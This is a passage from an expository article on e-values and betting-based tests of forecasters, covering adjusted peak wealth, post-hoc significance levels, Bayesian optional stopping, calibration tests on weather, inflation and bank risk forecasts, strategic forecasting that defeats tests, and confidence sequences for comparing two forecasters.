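For any peak above 4, √y − 1 gives more than √y/2, although it gives nothing for a record that never rises above 1. With √y/2, the peak has to reach 1,600 before the adjusted value is 20. An evaluator who only wants to reject the baseline at the 5% level has no reason to adjust, because crossing 20 is enough. Adjusters are for someone who wants to multiply the result by other e-values or average it with them. They also fix the stopping problem that Choe and Ramdas found, because an adjusted peak is an e-value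 at any time, whatever information was used to choose that time. In their simulation, the adjusted wealth averaged 0.60 when they stopped at five zeros.

Dawid and colleagues present adjusters as insurance. The bettor can leave half his money in the original strategy and insure the other half with √y/2. In December he has at least ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5. If the original strategy later loses nearly everything, he still has 2.5. *Probability-free pricing of adjusted American lookbacks* (2011) applies the same mathematics to financial options whose payoff depends on the highest price so far. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that an adjusted peak never falls, so nobody can regret having collected more data.

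Insurance matters most when the bettor's strategy fits the truth badly. Shafer, Shen and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a coin with a 63% chance of heads and bet against the hypothesis that it was fair, as if the chance were 75%. The wealth reached 7.3 × 10¹⁵ at one point but ended at 2.2. A bettor insured with 0.1 × y^0.9 ended with 2.2 × 10¹³. The chance of heads stayed at 63% throughout, and at that chance the logarithm of the wealth has no tendency to rise or fall, so it wanders further and further in both directions. The same would happen in the earlier forecasting example if the forecaster said 80% and was right about 66% of the time.

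### Choosing the significance level afterwards

An evaluator who planned to test at 5% may want to announce a rejection at 1% after seeing strong results. With an ordinary test, choosing the level this way can increase the expected harm from false rejections. Suppose that a false rejection at level α causes harm of 1/α, because people rely more on a stricter verdict. A false rejection then causes harm of 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. If the evaluator fixes either level in advance, the expected harm under a true null hypothesis is 1, since 0.05 × 20 = 0.01 × 100 = 1. If she instead announces 1% whenever the p-value is below 1%, and 5% when it is between 1% and 5%, the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8. Allowing 0.1% as well raises it to 2.7, and it grows without limit as ever stricter levels are added.

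With an e-value, she may announce level α only if the e-value is at least 1/α. The harm then never exceeds the e-value, so its expected value is at most 1 however she picks the level. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, write this type of guarantee as

E[P(false rejection | α̃)/α̃] ≤ 1,

where α̃ is the level chosen after seeing the data.

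This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary error rate because, as Koobs and Koning stress, it holds on average over the levels she might choose, not for each level separately. Even if she announces a rejection at 1% only when the wealth has reached 100, every such rejection is wrong when the null hypothesis is true. If she also announces rejections at 50% when the wealth is 2, she may reject as many as half of all true null hypotheses. Readers who want a 5% false-alarm rate still need her to commit to a threshold of 20.

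A peak of 100 lets her reject at 1% if she named that level in advance. If she chooses the level after seeing the peak, she has to use an e-value, and applying √y/2 to the peak gives only 5, which allows a rejection at 20%.

Chugg and colleagues report that the only p-values with this protection against levels chosen after the fact are the inverses of e-values. The editors of the special issue of ERCIM News state more generally that evidence people can reuse for arbitrary later decisions, with its guarantees intact, must be an e-value. In the same issue, Eugenio Clerico, a statistician at Oxford, plays down the novelty in *E-values Are Just (Some) P-values* (Clerico, 2026). He argues that the inverse of an e-value is a p-value that meets stricter requirements, so the theory specializes p-values and does not discard them. He is right mathematically, but the stricter requirements lead to a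 larger p-value in our example. Sixteen hits in twenty gave a p-value of 0.6% with a fixed number of forecasts, while the bettor's e-value was 47, and its inverse is 2.1%.

### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

A Bayesian may regard all of this as unnecessary. Suppose she thinks the forecaster's hit rate is equally likely to be 50%, as the baseline implies, or 80%, as the forecaster says. Her odds after seeing the data are her prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Here the Bayes factor in favour of 80% is the bettor's wealth W, so her probability that the baseline is right is 1/(1 + W). A stopping rule that depends only on the outcomes so far multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In 1963 Ward Edwards and his co-authors concluded that "the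 rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation".

On this view, the probability that the baseline is right was about 1% in May, when the bettor had 100, and is 11% in December, regardless of the earlier peak. A Bayesian who updates her beliefs is answering a different question from an evaluator who insures her evidence. Shafer, Shen and colleagues point out that discounting the peak doesn't help the Bayesian either, because putting an adjusted value of 5 into the formula would give 17%, which is not her posterior probability.

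Peter Armitage showed in 1961 that even a Bayesian can sometimes keep sampling until she reaches the conclusion she wants. Shafer, Shen and colleagues give a version with coins, which also fits forecasts. The null hypothesis is that the hit rate is at most 50%, and the alternative is that it is higher, with all rates within each range equally likely. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the null hypothesis is true, but the Bayes factor against it will eventually exceed any number. It will also eventually fall below any positive number, so a Bayesian could wait for either conclusion. In practice the danger is small, because the largest swings could take longer than the lifetime of the universe. In one simulation of 10,000 tosses, the Bayes factor peaked at 272 and ended at 3.7, and even that much evidence was unusual.

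The example shows why a Bayes factor is not always an e-value. The factor is 0.75/0.25 = 3 after one hit and 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 after one miss, so at a true hit rate of 50% it averages 1.67, above the permitted 1. It does average 1 over the prior for the null hypothesis, under which the mean hit rate is 25%, but an e-value must average at most 1 at every rate the null hypothesis allows. A Bayes factor is always an e-value when the null hypothesis is a single probability distribution, because there is then nothing to average over. In the one-sided example, putting all the prior weight of the null hypothesis on 50% changes the factors to 1.5 and 0.5, which keeps the average at or below 1 at every allowed rate.

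According to Chugg and colleagues, this repair works quite generally: whatever prior the analyst chooses for the alternative, under mild conditions exactly one prior for the null hypothesis makes the Bayes factor an e-value. Sometimes a conventional prior already makes it one. For example, one common Bayes factor for the t-test, which asks whether normally distributed data with unknown spread have mean 0, remains valid under optional stopping whatever the spread.

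Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald objected to the Bayesian position on different grounds in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021). In their examples, as Chugg and colleagues describe them, some of the formal rules that supply default priors depend on the sampling plan, so changing the plan changes the prior and the Bayes factor. If nobody has decided how many studies there will be, the Bayes factor may be undefined. An analyst can avoid this by fixing her prior beforehand as her honest opinion, but her Bayes factor still has no general guarantee on its false-alarm rate.

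Choosing when to stop can also mislead someone when none of the hypotheses she considers is true. In the simulation with the 63% coin, someone who allowed only for 50% and 75% could have stopped when the wealth peaked, almost certain that the chance was 75%. She could also have stopped around the 7,000th toss, when the wealth was about 10⁻¹⁵, almost certain that the coin was fair. Shafer, Shen and colleagues conclude that it is legitimate to collect data until the data refute a hypothesis, but that the refutation does not prove the rival hypothesis. A huge Bayes factor in favour of a forecaster who says 80% is therefore good evidence that the baseline is wrong, but poor evidence that 80% is right.

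### How e-values compare with the older measures

In the September 2026 issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Chugg and colleagues compared e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria. They took most of the criteria from the traditions that favour the older measures and added some of their own. The table gives the results most relevant to a forecaster's record.

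| Criterion | P-values | Likelihood ratios between two single distributions | Bayes factors with a subjective prior | E-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the false-alarm rate | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Handles a null hypothesis that covers many distributions | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Needs no rival hypothesis | yes | no | no | yes |
| Reason for stopping doesn't matter | no | yes | yes | e-processes only |
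| Favours the true hypothesis as data accumulate | no | yes | yes | some |
| Same result for every analyst | partly | yes | no | partly |

Optional stopping can invalidate a p-value even when the sample size doesn't change. In a variant of the trial with 50 patients, the boss hears only that the result is promising and offers to pay for 30 more. When he learns that the p-value is 10%, he withdraws the offer, and the trial ends at 50 as planned. The p-value is still invalid, because the trial would have continued if the first 50 results had been different. An evaluator often can't say what she would have done with a different record, but she doesn't need to if she uses an e-process.

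Two of the three authors, Ramdas and Grünwald, helped to develop the theory of e-values, and the criteria they added concern the flexible designs that e-values are meant to handle. They acknowledge that the list is not a scorecard, that the amount of evidence depends on how the analyst chooses to bet, and that statisticians agree less about what makes a good e-value than about what makes a good p-value. Two evaluators with the same forecasts and outcomes can therefore report 47 and 10.3, as the bettors in the earlier example did after sixteen hits in twenty. Both are valid if each evaluator chose her betting strategy beforehand. If one of them calculates both and reports the larger, she is again choosing with hindsight, but she can safely report the average.

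## Does passing a calibration test show that a forecaster knows anything?

A bettor can use a forecaster's advice to bet against a baseline, or he can bet against the forecaster, as the doubter did in Shafer's weather example. In the second case, his wealth is evidence against the forecaster's probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to every outcome she names and is right 65% of the time. A bettor who suspects her hit rate is 65% multiplies his wealth by 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 after each hit and by 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 after each miss. If her 80% were right, these factors would average 1. At a hit rate of 65%, the natural log of his wealth grows by an average of 0.061 per forecast, so he reaches 20 times his starting wealth after about 49 forecasts. A bettor against the 50% baseline takes about 66. A long enough record can therefore discredit both her 80% and the baseline.

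Neither bettor needs to know how she makes her forecasts. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts she issued and the outcomes that followed. He called this approach prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". An evaluator who follows it ignores the forecaster's model, her reasons and what she would have forecast if earlier outcomes had been different.

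### Betting against forecasts of a quantity

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days for which she says 70%. Forecasters of temperature or inflation often state a whole distribution instead of a single probability. An evaluator can check such a forecast by calculating the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one observed. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 10 degrees and standard deviation 2, and the observed temperature is 12, the PIT is 0.84. A calibrated forecaster's PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITs pile up near 1 if the forecasts are usually too low, at both ends if the distributions are too narrow, and in the middle if the distributions are too wide.

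Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, turn this into a bet. Before each outcome, the bettor draws a curve from 0 to 1 that never goes below zero and has area 1 under it. His wealth is then multiplied by the curve's height at the PIT. If the PITs are evenly spread, the average height equals the area, which is 1, so the multiplier is an e-value. A bettor who thinks the forecasts are too low might choose the curve 2z, which multiplies his wealth by 1.68 at a PIT of 0.84 and by 0.4 at a PIT of 0.2.

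In this method, the bettor learns his curve from earlier PITs, either by fitting a beta distribution (a flexible two-parameter family) or by smoothing the histogram. He normally doesn't bet on the first ten forecasts. With the smoothed curve, he also holds back a fraction 1/t of his wealth at forecast t, so that one surprise can't bankrupt him. In simulations with 360 forecasts, this test detected bad calibration about as often as standard tests if the bettor could stop once his wealth reached 20. It detected bad calibration less often when only his final wealth counted.

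They then tested weather forecasts for 22 German stations. The forecasts came from the European weather centre's model, with statistical corrections fitted to data up to 2008. The test period ran from 2009 to March 2014, with about 1,870 usable days per station. The bettor used the first 366 days only to learn his curve. For many stations his wealth gave decisive evidence against calibration. On the island of Helgoland, his bets on the next day's temperature made money mainly from January to June, because the forecasts were too cold in those months and roughly right afterwards.

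The most instructive station is Schwerin, where forecasts of the next day's wind gusts were biased throughout the test, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011. A bettor against these forecasts had more than 10 million times his starting money at that point and almost nothing at the end of the test. Because the two biases cancelled out, the PITs for the whole period look nearly even, and a histogram drawn on the last day would not have revealed the bias.

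A bettor who uses the curve 2z can lose quickly in this situation. While the PITs follow that curve, his log wealth grows by an average of 0.19 per forecast. If they flip to 2(1 − z), it falls by an average of 0.81 per forecast until he changes his curve, so each day of losses cancels more than four days of gains. The 2011 peak in his wealth still counts against the forecasts if it reached a threshold that the evaluator had named beforehand.

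### Inflation forecasts and banks' risk forecasts

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the method to nine forecasting models. They re-estimated each model every month on the data up to that month, which gave 470 forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict inflation jointly with other economic series, were overconfident in most cases. For the United States, the wealth of a bettor against them rose sharply during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, to between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶ depending on the version and how far ahead it forecast.

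For comparison, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the PITs of the whole period depart from an even spread. It did not reject these models' one-month-ahead forecasts for either the United States or the euro area. It also did not reject the euro-area forecasts of a dynamic factor model, which condenses many economic series into a few common movements (the p-value was 81.5%). The bettor's wealth against that model stayed near 1 for most of the period, then began rising in late 2022 and reached about 10 million as inflation ran higher than the forecast distributions implied. At the threshold of 100 that Grob and colleagues favour, luck alone would produce at most about one false alarm on average across the 108 tests, which covered nine models, three regions and four forecast horizons.

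The older test sometimes gave stronger evidence than the bettor did. For three-month forecasts of US inflation by a random forest, a machine-learning method, it gave a p-value of 1.6%, while the bettor found no evidence. However, that p-value assumes independent outcomes, and three-month forecasts made every month cover overlapping periods.

A model can fail a calibration test and still be the best one available. A simple autoregressive model had the smallest errors of the nine models forecasting US inflation one month ahead, but Grob and colleagues still found notable miscalibration in it, mostly from the 1990s.

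Bank regulators worry about errors in one direction only, since a bank that understates its risks may hold too little capital. The Basel Committee's standard measure of market risk is expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, here the worst 2.5%. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, construct a bet against it. Suppose a bank states that it will lose more than 2% on 2.5% of days, and that its average loss on those days is 3%. The bet pays nothing if the loss is 2% or less, and otherwise

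(loss − 2)/(0.025 × (3 − 2)).

The bet pays 40 on a day with a 3% loss and 120 on a day with a 5% loss. If the bank's statement is right, one day in forty is bad and the bet pays an average of 40 on those days, so its expected payoff is 1. If the true average loss on bad days is 4%, the expected payoff is 2. Since the bet pays nothing on most days, the regulator stakes little. If she stakes 2% of her wealth each day, her wealth is multiplied by 0.98 on a quiet day and by 1.78 on a day with a 3% loss. She doesn't need to assume anything about how the losses arise.

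Wang and colleagues tried this on daily losses of the NASDAQ index from January 2005 to December 2021. For each of five methods, the table gives the average forecast of expected shortfall and the number of trading days before the bettor's wealth reached 2, 5 and 10.

| Method behind the forecasts | Average forecast | Days to reach 2 | Days to reach 5 | Days to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.68% | 540 | 610 | 713 |
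| t-distribution (more extreme losses) | 3.00% | 540 | 933 | 1,381 |
| Skewed t-distribution | 3.20% | 540 | 2,639 | 2,889 |
| Skewed t-distribution, raised by 10% | 3.52% | never | never | never |
| Recent losses only, no model | 3.66% | 756 | 862 | 931 |

The last method was the most cautious on average, but at the two higher thresholds the test flagged it sooner than it flagged the skewed t-distribution, probably because the method's moving window of past losses reacted too slowly when the crisis came. The low thresholds suit early warnings. Ville's inequality guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 50% for a threshold of 2 and 10% for a threshold of 10, but in simulations with correct forecasts and 500 trading days, the rates were about 12% and 0.5%.

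### What a bettor's failure leaves open

In all these tests, large wealth is evidence against the forecaster, but small wealth doesn't show that her forecasts are correct, because the record may be too short to reveal their errors. When Wang and colleagues simulated a bank that lowered correct forecasts of expected shortfall by 10%, the bettor's wealth reached 10 within 500 trading days in only 3.6% of runs.

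The bettor may also bet on the wrong thing, as in Schwerin after 2011. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) extends the test to whole maps of wind speed over Europe by first reducing each map to a single number, such as its average or variance. A bettor who looks only at the average can't detect that the forecast maps are too smooth.

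To give a forecaster credit, an evaluator has to start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the forecaster is bad, and see whether the record refutes it. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. The evaluator chooses a margin, the smallest error she would consider serious, and the null hypothesis is that the forecaster's error is at least that large.

Suppose the forecaster always says 80% and the margin is 5 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that her hit rate is at most 75% or at least 85%. One bettor bets against rates of 75% or less, multiplying his wealth by 0.80/0.75 = 1.07 after a hit and by 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 after a miss. Another bets against rates of 85% or more, multiplying his wealth by 0.94 after a hit and by 1.33 after a miss. As in the earlier example with two games, the smaller of the two bettors' wealth is an e-process. When both have at least 20, the evaluator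 can declare the forecaster calibrated to within 5 points.

This takes far more data than refuting the 50% baseline, for which 16 forecasts were enough. If her hit rate really is 80%, the slower bettor needs about 430 forecasts on average, and waiting for both bettors takes longer. With a margin of 10 points, he needs about 120.

The margin is also hard to justify. Koobs and Koning advise regulators to ask for the smallest margin that the data support instead of a verdict at one fixed margin, unless their decision depends on that particular margin. With the two bettors above and a threshold of 20, the evaluator could report a margin of 11 points after 80 hits in 100 forecasts and about 5 points after 320 hits in 400. The chance that she ever reports too small a margin is at most 5%. Critics have objected that a margin taken from the data passes its own test by construction. Koobs and Koning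 reply that a bound on the error is more useful to a decision maker than a yes or no, and that its guarantee is just as formal.

Even this stricter test checks only the average hit rate. If the forecaster's chance of a hit alternated between 60% and 100%, both bettors would still get rich. Her 80% forecasts would be calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could forecast much better.

### Calibration without knowledge

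Foster and Hart (2023) give an extreme example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

A forecaster can even be wrong every day without failing a PIT test. In an example that Arnold and colleagues adapt, tomorrow's value is today's plus a normally distributed error. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to shift a copy of the correct distribution up or down by one unit, then forecasts an equal mixture of the shifted copy and the original. Her upward and downward mistakes cancel, so her PITs are uniform. A bettor who saw the coin could make money from her, but not one who sees only past PITs.

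These two forecasters pass because of how the outcomes happen to turn out, but a strategic forecaster can ensure that it passes whatever the outcomes are.

### Forecasting to defeat the bettor

In *Defensive forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer study a game in which the bettor announces his rule for each round before the forecaster speaks. For a yes/no event, a ticket pays 1 if the event happens, and its price is the probability p that she names. His rule S(p) states how many tickets he will buy at each price, with negative numbers for tickets he sells. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, his profit is

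S(p) × (y − p).

They assume that S is continuous, so that a tiny change in the price never makes his bet jump. There are then three cases.

- If S is positive at every price, she says 100%. He pays 1 for tickets that can never be worth more than 1.
- If S is negative at every price, she says 0%. He gives away tickets for nothing and can only lose.
- Otherwise S is zero somewhere, because a continuous function can't pass from positive to negative without crossing zero. She names a price at which it is zero, and he doesn't bet.

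His wealth therefore never grows, whatever happens. *Defensive forecasting* states this in its main theorem. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Akimichi Takemura first found a version of the result in 2004. The result also holds when outcomes can take any value in a bounded range, such as temperature, and when the bettor reveals his rule one round at a time.

The forecaster can do this without knowing anything about the weather herself, but she does use the bettor's knowledge of it. Suppose he has learned from the record that it rains on 65% of days like today, so he bets on rain if her forecast is below 65% and against rain if it is above. She therefore forecasts 65%. Her forecasts are then about as good as the estimates behind his bets, which could be quite good if his betting rule is well designed.

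She can also defend herself against several bettors at once. If she treats ten of them as a single bettor who splits his money equally among them, she can keep their combined wealth from ever exceeding its starting value. Each bettor can then have at most ten times what he started with, so none can reach 20 times.

The defence fails if the bettor uses information that the forecaster lacks, such as a radar image, because she then can't tell where his rule crosses zero. Wang and colleagues point out that a bank doesn't know how the regulator will choose stakes, and that the regulator may set them after seeing the bank's forecast. They worry more about a cruder trick, in which a bank overstates its risks for a while and then understates them. If the regulator bases the stakes only on the last 250 or 500 days, the cautious period soon drops out of the calculation.

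### When the forecaster can toss coins

Continuity matters because a bettor whose rule has a jump in it can beat any forecaster who doesn't randomize. Suppose he buys tickets whenever she says less than 50% and sells them otherwise. Dawid described a sequence of outcomes in which the event happens exactly when she says less than 50%, so she is wrong and he profits every time. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature, which Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomize.

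*Asymptotic Calibration* proves that a forecaster who may randomize can bring her stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies for every possible sequence of outcomes. Nature has to choose each outcome without knowing the result of her randomization. In a simplified version of the method, she uses only the probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, she keeps a running total of the outcomes minus the stated probabilities on the days when she used it. A positive total means that the event happened more often on those days than she said it would. The total can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so either some probability has a total of zero, or there are two neighboring probabilities where the lower has a positive total and the higher has a negative one.

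If a total is zero, she names that value. Otherwise she chooses at random between the two neighbours so that their totals cancel on average. With totals of 3 at 60% and −1 at 70%, she says 60% a quarter of the time and 70% the rest of the time. Whether it rains or not, the expected damage to one total is offset by the expected repair to the other, apart from an error that depends on the gap between the values and so shrinks with a finer grid.

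The argument again uses a crossing from positive to negative, but the forecaster randomizes instead of finding an exact zero. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomized defence from the continuous one by smoothing the bettor's rule until it is continuous. For a yes/no event, the forecaster never needs to randomize between more than two forecasts.

### Could a cleverer test catch her?

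In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a result that covers every test of a single forecaster over a fixed number of periods, not only calibration tests. The forecaster submits a theory, meaning a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes, and the test accepts or rejects it once the outcomes are in. The result requires only that the test rarely reject the true theory, say at most 5% of the time.

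The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew the distribution Nature used to draw the outcomes, she could announce it and pass at least 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, a player who can secure some chance of winning by moving second can secure the same chance by moving first, if she can randomize. The forecaster can therefore choose her theory at random in a way that passes at least 95% of the time, up to an arbitrarily small error, for every possible sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, likewise conclude that no test can discredit a strategic expert within any given number of periods if the evaluator doesn't restrict the theories she may propose. The minimax argument shows that a suitable way to randomize exists but doesn't provide a practical way to compute it for a long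 record.

Removing the deadline helps only if the evaluator also asks for more than a list of daily forecasts. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that an ignorant forecaster can also pass tests that may run forever, if the decision to reject on any date depends only on what her theory predicted up to that date. Any test that she can't pass has to use her predictions for situations that have not arisen by the time of the rejection, such as what she would predict next month if it rained every day until then.

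That is a drawback of Dawid's principle. A record of the forecasts she actually made doesn't contain such predictions, and a bettor's wealth doesn't depend on them.

An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing every test. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that if the forecaster has to announce her complete theory in advance, there is a test that the true theory passes with probability 1 but that an ignorant forecaster, however she randomizes, is certain to fail on infinitely many of the possible sequences. Olszewski and Sandroni construct another in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). Both tests need a complete theory and a record with no fixed end, so they are hard to use on a real forecaster, who may not know in advance what she would forecast after a month of rain.

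### Why a second forecaster helps

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that the problem largely disappears when there are two forecasters and one of them knows the true probabilities. Their test compares the probabilities each gave to what happened, using the likelihood ratio that the bettor's wealth tracks. It requires no hypothetical forecasts and reaches any desired reliability in a fixed time.

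Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest. Anna knows which days are which, while Ben says 50% every day and is perfectly calibrated. If a bettor uses Anna's probabilities to bet at Ben's odds, the natural log of the bettor's wealth grows by an average of 0.368 per forecast, so it takes about 8 forecasts to multiply the starting money by 20. Ben can't prevent this by randomizing his forecasts or studying the test. If he bets at Anna's odds, which are fair, Ville's inequality gives him at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying his money by 20. He can avoid losing to Anna only by making nearly the same forecasts as she does, which would make his forecasts nearly as useful as hers.

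In the same year Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. For example, if it rains on 90% of the days when Anna says 90% and Ben says 50%, Anna passes and Ben fails. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test whatever the others do. A variant of the test prevents several forecasters from all being sure of passing when none of them knows the true probabilities, but it also fails some forecasters who do know them.

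The comparison with Anna works because Ben has to do more than avoid rejection. So does a forecaster who wants to refute a baseline, since no trick helps her if the baseline is right. But if the baseline is poor, she may need to know very little. If an event happens on 5% of days, for example, a forecaster who always says 5% will soon refute a baseline of 50%.

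## How can one forecaster be shown to beat another as outcomes arrive?

A forecaster can refute a baseline without forecasting better than it does. The forecaster who always says 80% and is right 65% of the time can refute the 50% baseline if the record is long enough. Yet her Brier score averages 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25, the same as the baseline's. To show that a forecaster is better than the baseline, an evaluator has to test a null hypothesis about the scores.

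### A bet on the score difference

Henzi and Ziegel construct such a test for yes/no events. The baseline gives the event probability p and the forecaster gives it probability q. Once the outcome y is known, their scores are S(p, y) and S(q, y), and lower is better. The null hypothesis is that the baseline's expected score is at least as good as the forecaster's. The bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by

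1 + λ × (S(p, y) − S(q, y))/M.

Here M is the amount by which the baseline's score is better when the outcome favours the baseline, and λ is the share of wealth the bettor then loses. The expected factor is at most 1 exactly when the expected score difference is zero or negative, so the factor is an e-value. Henzi and Ziegel also prove that any e-value whose expected value is above 1 whenever the null hypothesis is false must have this form, so the bettor only has to choose λ.

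In the example, the score difference is 0.21 after a hit and −0.39 after a miss, so M is 0.39. The two forecasts are equally good at a hit rate of 65%, since the break-even point under the Brier score is always halfway between the two forecasts. A bettor who believes the forecaster's 80% maximizes his growth rate with λ = 0.43. A hit then multiplies his wealth by 0.80/0.65 = 1.23, and a miss multiplies it by 0.20/0.35 = 0.57. After eight hits in ten, his wealth is 1.7, compared with 6.9 in the earlier game against the baseline's probabilities. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time, he needs about 55 forecasts to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 16 in the earlier game.

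The table gives the approximate number of forecasts for other hit rates, assuming that the bettor knows the rate and stakes accordingly.

| How often she is right | Her average Brier lead | Forecasts to refute "50% is the right probability" | Forecasts to refute "the baseline's Brier score is at least as good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.03 | 149 | null hypothesis is true |
| 65% | 0 | 66 | null hypothesis is true |
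| 70% | 0.03 | 36 | 532 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 16 | 55 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 8 | 18 |

The null hypothesis about scores is harder to refute because it includes every hit rate up to 65%, not just the case where the baseline's probabilities are true. The bettor therefore has to make money at odds that would be fair if the hit rate were 65%.

The break-even point depends on the scoring rule. With the logarithmic score it is 66.1%, and the wait at a hit rate of 80% rises to about 63 forecasts. An evaluator could also test whether the baseline is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. Henzi and Ziegel show that this hypothesis holds only if the hit rate is at most 50%, and that the best bet against it is the original likelihood ratio, with factors of 1.6 and 0.4. The 16 forecasts in the original game are therefore enough to show that she beats the baseline under at least one proper scoring rule,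 but not that she does so under the Brier score.

In practice the bettor doesn't know the forecaster's hit rate. If she is right 70% of the time, she is still better than the baseline, but a bettor who stakes as if her 80% were correct will lose his money. In simulations, Henzi and Ziegel found that trusting the forecaster's own probability worked clearly worse than assuming a rate between the break-even point and her forecast. In one version, they added a quarter of the baseline's probability to three quarters of the forecaster's, which gives 72.5% here. The bettor's money is then multiplied by 1.12 when she is right and by 0.79 when she is wrong. He makes money at a hit rate of 70%, but at 80% he needs about 77 forecasts instead of 55.

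### Better at some step, or better on average

Because the bettor can vary λ from one forecast to the next, his winnings are evidence against the strong null hypothesis, that the forecaster is no better than the baseline at any single step. Refuting it shows only that she was better at some step.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a forecaster who is better than her rival by 0.1 points every seventh day and worse by 1 point on the other six. On average she trails by 0.84 points a day. A bettor who notices the pattern can bet only on the seventh days and get rich. He will refute the strong null, even though her rival is the better choice overall.

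The weak null is that her expected lead, averaged from the start of the record up to any given time, is never above zero. In this example the weak null is true, so a valid test will rarely reject it. The strong null implies the weak null but not vice versa, so the weak null is harder to refute.

Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that the strong null is a strong hypothesis, but they recommend testing it when someone proposes a new method to replace an established one, because being better in at least some situations is "a minimal requirement" for the new method. Choe and Ramdas add the case of a data scientist who compares two versions of the same model, one of which uses more information. The version with less information might well never be better. With two unrelated forecasters, hardly anyone would expect one to be at least as good as the other every day, so people learn little from refuting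 the strong null.

The distinction between the two nulls matters because the bettor can vary his stakes. Suppose instead that he always risks the same share κ of his wealth per point of score difference. If her expected lead on forecast i is mᵢ, the expected factor is 1 + κmᵢ. Dividing each factor by its expected value would make the game fair. The product of these expected values is at most exp(κ(m₁ + … + mₜ)), which is at most 1 under the weak null, so his actual wealth never exceeds the wealth from the fair game. His wealth is therefore an e-process for the weak null too. In the 80% example the forecasts and the stake never change, so the factors of 1.23 and 0.57 give a valid test of both nulls. A bettor who backed the forecaster who is better every seventh day would quickly be ruined if he kept his stake constant.

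### A running interval for the lead

An e-value measures the evidence that one forecaster is better, but not how much better she is. To estimate that, an evaluator needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one per time point. In a 95% confidence sequence, there is at most a 5% chance that even one interval misses the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval limits the chance of a miss to 5% only at a time fixed in advance.

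Choe and Ramdas construct one for the average lead. They assume nothing about how the outcomes or forecasts arise, except that the score differences stay within a known limit. Let dᵢ be the score difference on forecast i and mᵢ its expected value given everything known before the outcome. The evaluator observes dᵢ but never mᵢ. She can calculate the average of the dᵢ up to time t, Dₜ, and wants to know the average of the mᵢ, Δₜ. The total of the surprises so far is

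Sₜ = (d₁ − m₁) + … + (dₜ − mₜ) = t(Dₜ − Δₜ).

Sₜ is a martingale because each surprise has an expected value of zero given the past. A bound on Sₜ that holds at all times also limits how far the observed lead can be from the true one.

To get such a bound, Choe and Ramdas turn the surprises into the wealth of a bettor. Suppose every score difference lies between −c/2 and c/2. Before each outcome, the evaluator makes a guess gᵢ at the coming score difference, for example the average of the earlier ones. Let Vₜ be the sum of the squared errors (dᵢ − gᵢ)² so far. For any fixed λ between 0 and 1/c,

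Lₜ = exp(λSₜ − ψ(λ)Vₜ), with ψ(λ) = (−ln(1 − cλ) − cλ)/c²,

is a test supermartingale. The proof uses the inequality exp(λx − ψ(λ)x²) ≤ 1 + λx, which holds for every x of at least −c. Put x = dᵢ − gᵢ and multiply both sides by exp(λ(gᵢ − mᵢ)). The left side is now the factor by which Lₜ changes at step i. The right side has expected value exp(λ(gᵢ − mᵢ)) × (1 + λ(mᵢ − gᵢ)), which is at most 1 because 1 + u never exceeds eᵘ.

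By Ville's inequality, Lₜ has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. As long as it stays below 40, λSₜ is less than ln 40 + ψ(λ)Vₜ. The same argument with all signs reversed limits how far Sₜ can fall. Together they show that, with a probability of at least 95%, Δₜ lies at every time within

Dₜ ± (ln 40 + ψ(λ)Vₜ)/(λt).

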